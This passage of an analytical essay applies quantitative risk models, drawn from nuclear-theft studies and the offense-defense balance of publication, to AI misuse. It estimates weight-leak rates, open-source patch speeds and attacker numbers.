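Bunn uses the model mainly to compare policies. Suppose better security halves the success rate of both kinds of theft, makes black-market purchases 40 percent less likely to succeed, and thereby discourages a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk then falls from 29 to 14 percent, although thieves still succeed fairly often.

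The article gives an even lower ten-year risk, 9.4 percent, for a counterterrorism policy that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed. But that calculation mistakenly uses the yearly risk of 3.4 percent instead of the 5.6 percent chance of success per attempt. With the right figure, the ten-year risk is 15 percent, so the two policies are about equally good. If their effects are independent, doing both lowers the risk to 7 percent.

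The risk depends mostly on security at the weakest sites, because thieves look for those sites and are more likely to succeed there. A site with material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten. The weakest security also matters most among organizations that hold a model's weights, because one careless contractor can undo everyone else's precautions.

Bunn also warns that terrorists may respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons. Attackers who adapt like this would make any control less effective over time, and none of the constant-rate formulas accounts for that.

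### When attackers gain more than defenders

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It published the weights 264 days after announcing the model. By then, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine this kind of argument by asking whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain most from publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the research but not to produce it themselves. North Korea is probably in this zone for frontier AI.

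Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because many others lack the talent or computing power to reproduce a model. The Brown students showed that a skilled person could copy GPT-2, but not that everyone who might misuse it could.

They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is sound advice for setting a norm or a law, but it doesn't help a company predict what its own restraint will achieve when a competitor may publish an equivalent.

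Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders have a fix and how hard it is to distribute. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the master-key system. Criminals have also used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

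In the simple model, h is high for a web browser and low for door locks, old electrical equipment or diseases without a vaccine, so a few months' delay removes most of the harm in some cases and very little in others. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would damage security more often in AI than in ordinary computer security. They wrote before AI models could find thousands of software flaws. Defenders can patch many of the flaws that attackers would use, so the lessons of software disclosure now apply to AI hacking better than they expected.

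### What the AI evidence can supply

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models hacking roughly as Bunn modeled nuclear terrorism. It breaks nine kinds of attack into steps and estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. If these factors multiply, a control that halves the number of attackers and a defense that halves their success rate would together cut the harm to a quarter. The evidence about AI is much better for some of these factors than for others.

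| Input | Best available evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for small groups | Open-weight models trail by about four to seven months in hacking | The lag for abilities that are still closed |
| Attackers' speed in finding substitutes (λ) | Reports of distillation, theft and resale | How long each route takes |
| Defenders' speed (μ) | Anthropic's record of open-source patches | Repairs inside companies, and how soon users install them |
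| Rate of hardening (h) | Tests against simulated networks without defenders | Success against real defenses over several years |
| Leak rate | A handful of known leaks | Enough cases to estimate a rate |
| Number of attackers | A few historical groups such as Aum Shinrikyo | How many people would try |

The patch record allows a rough estimate of μ for open-source software. By November 2, 2026, maintainers had patched at most 39 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by May 22, not counting unannounced fixes. At a constant rate, this implies a μ of at most 1.1, or an average wait of at least 11 months. With Commey's λ of 0.95, defenders would then have about a 34 percent chance of finishing first within a six-month window. The true chance is probably lower, because a patch protects people only after they install it.

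Leak rates are harder to estimate. If three companies had each guarded their best weights for three years without a public leak, we still could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a rate as high as 0.33 leaks per company per year. The record would fit either excellent security or the invented rate of 0.2.

The number of groups that would attempt a catastrophe is the least certain input, and testing an AI model cannot reveal it. In the simple model, guessing 100 groups when the true number is ten raises the estimated risk from 10 to 63 percent. A tenfold error in this guess therefore changes the estimate as much as adding a control that stops nine in ten attackers.
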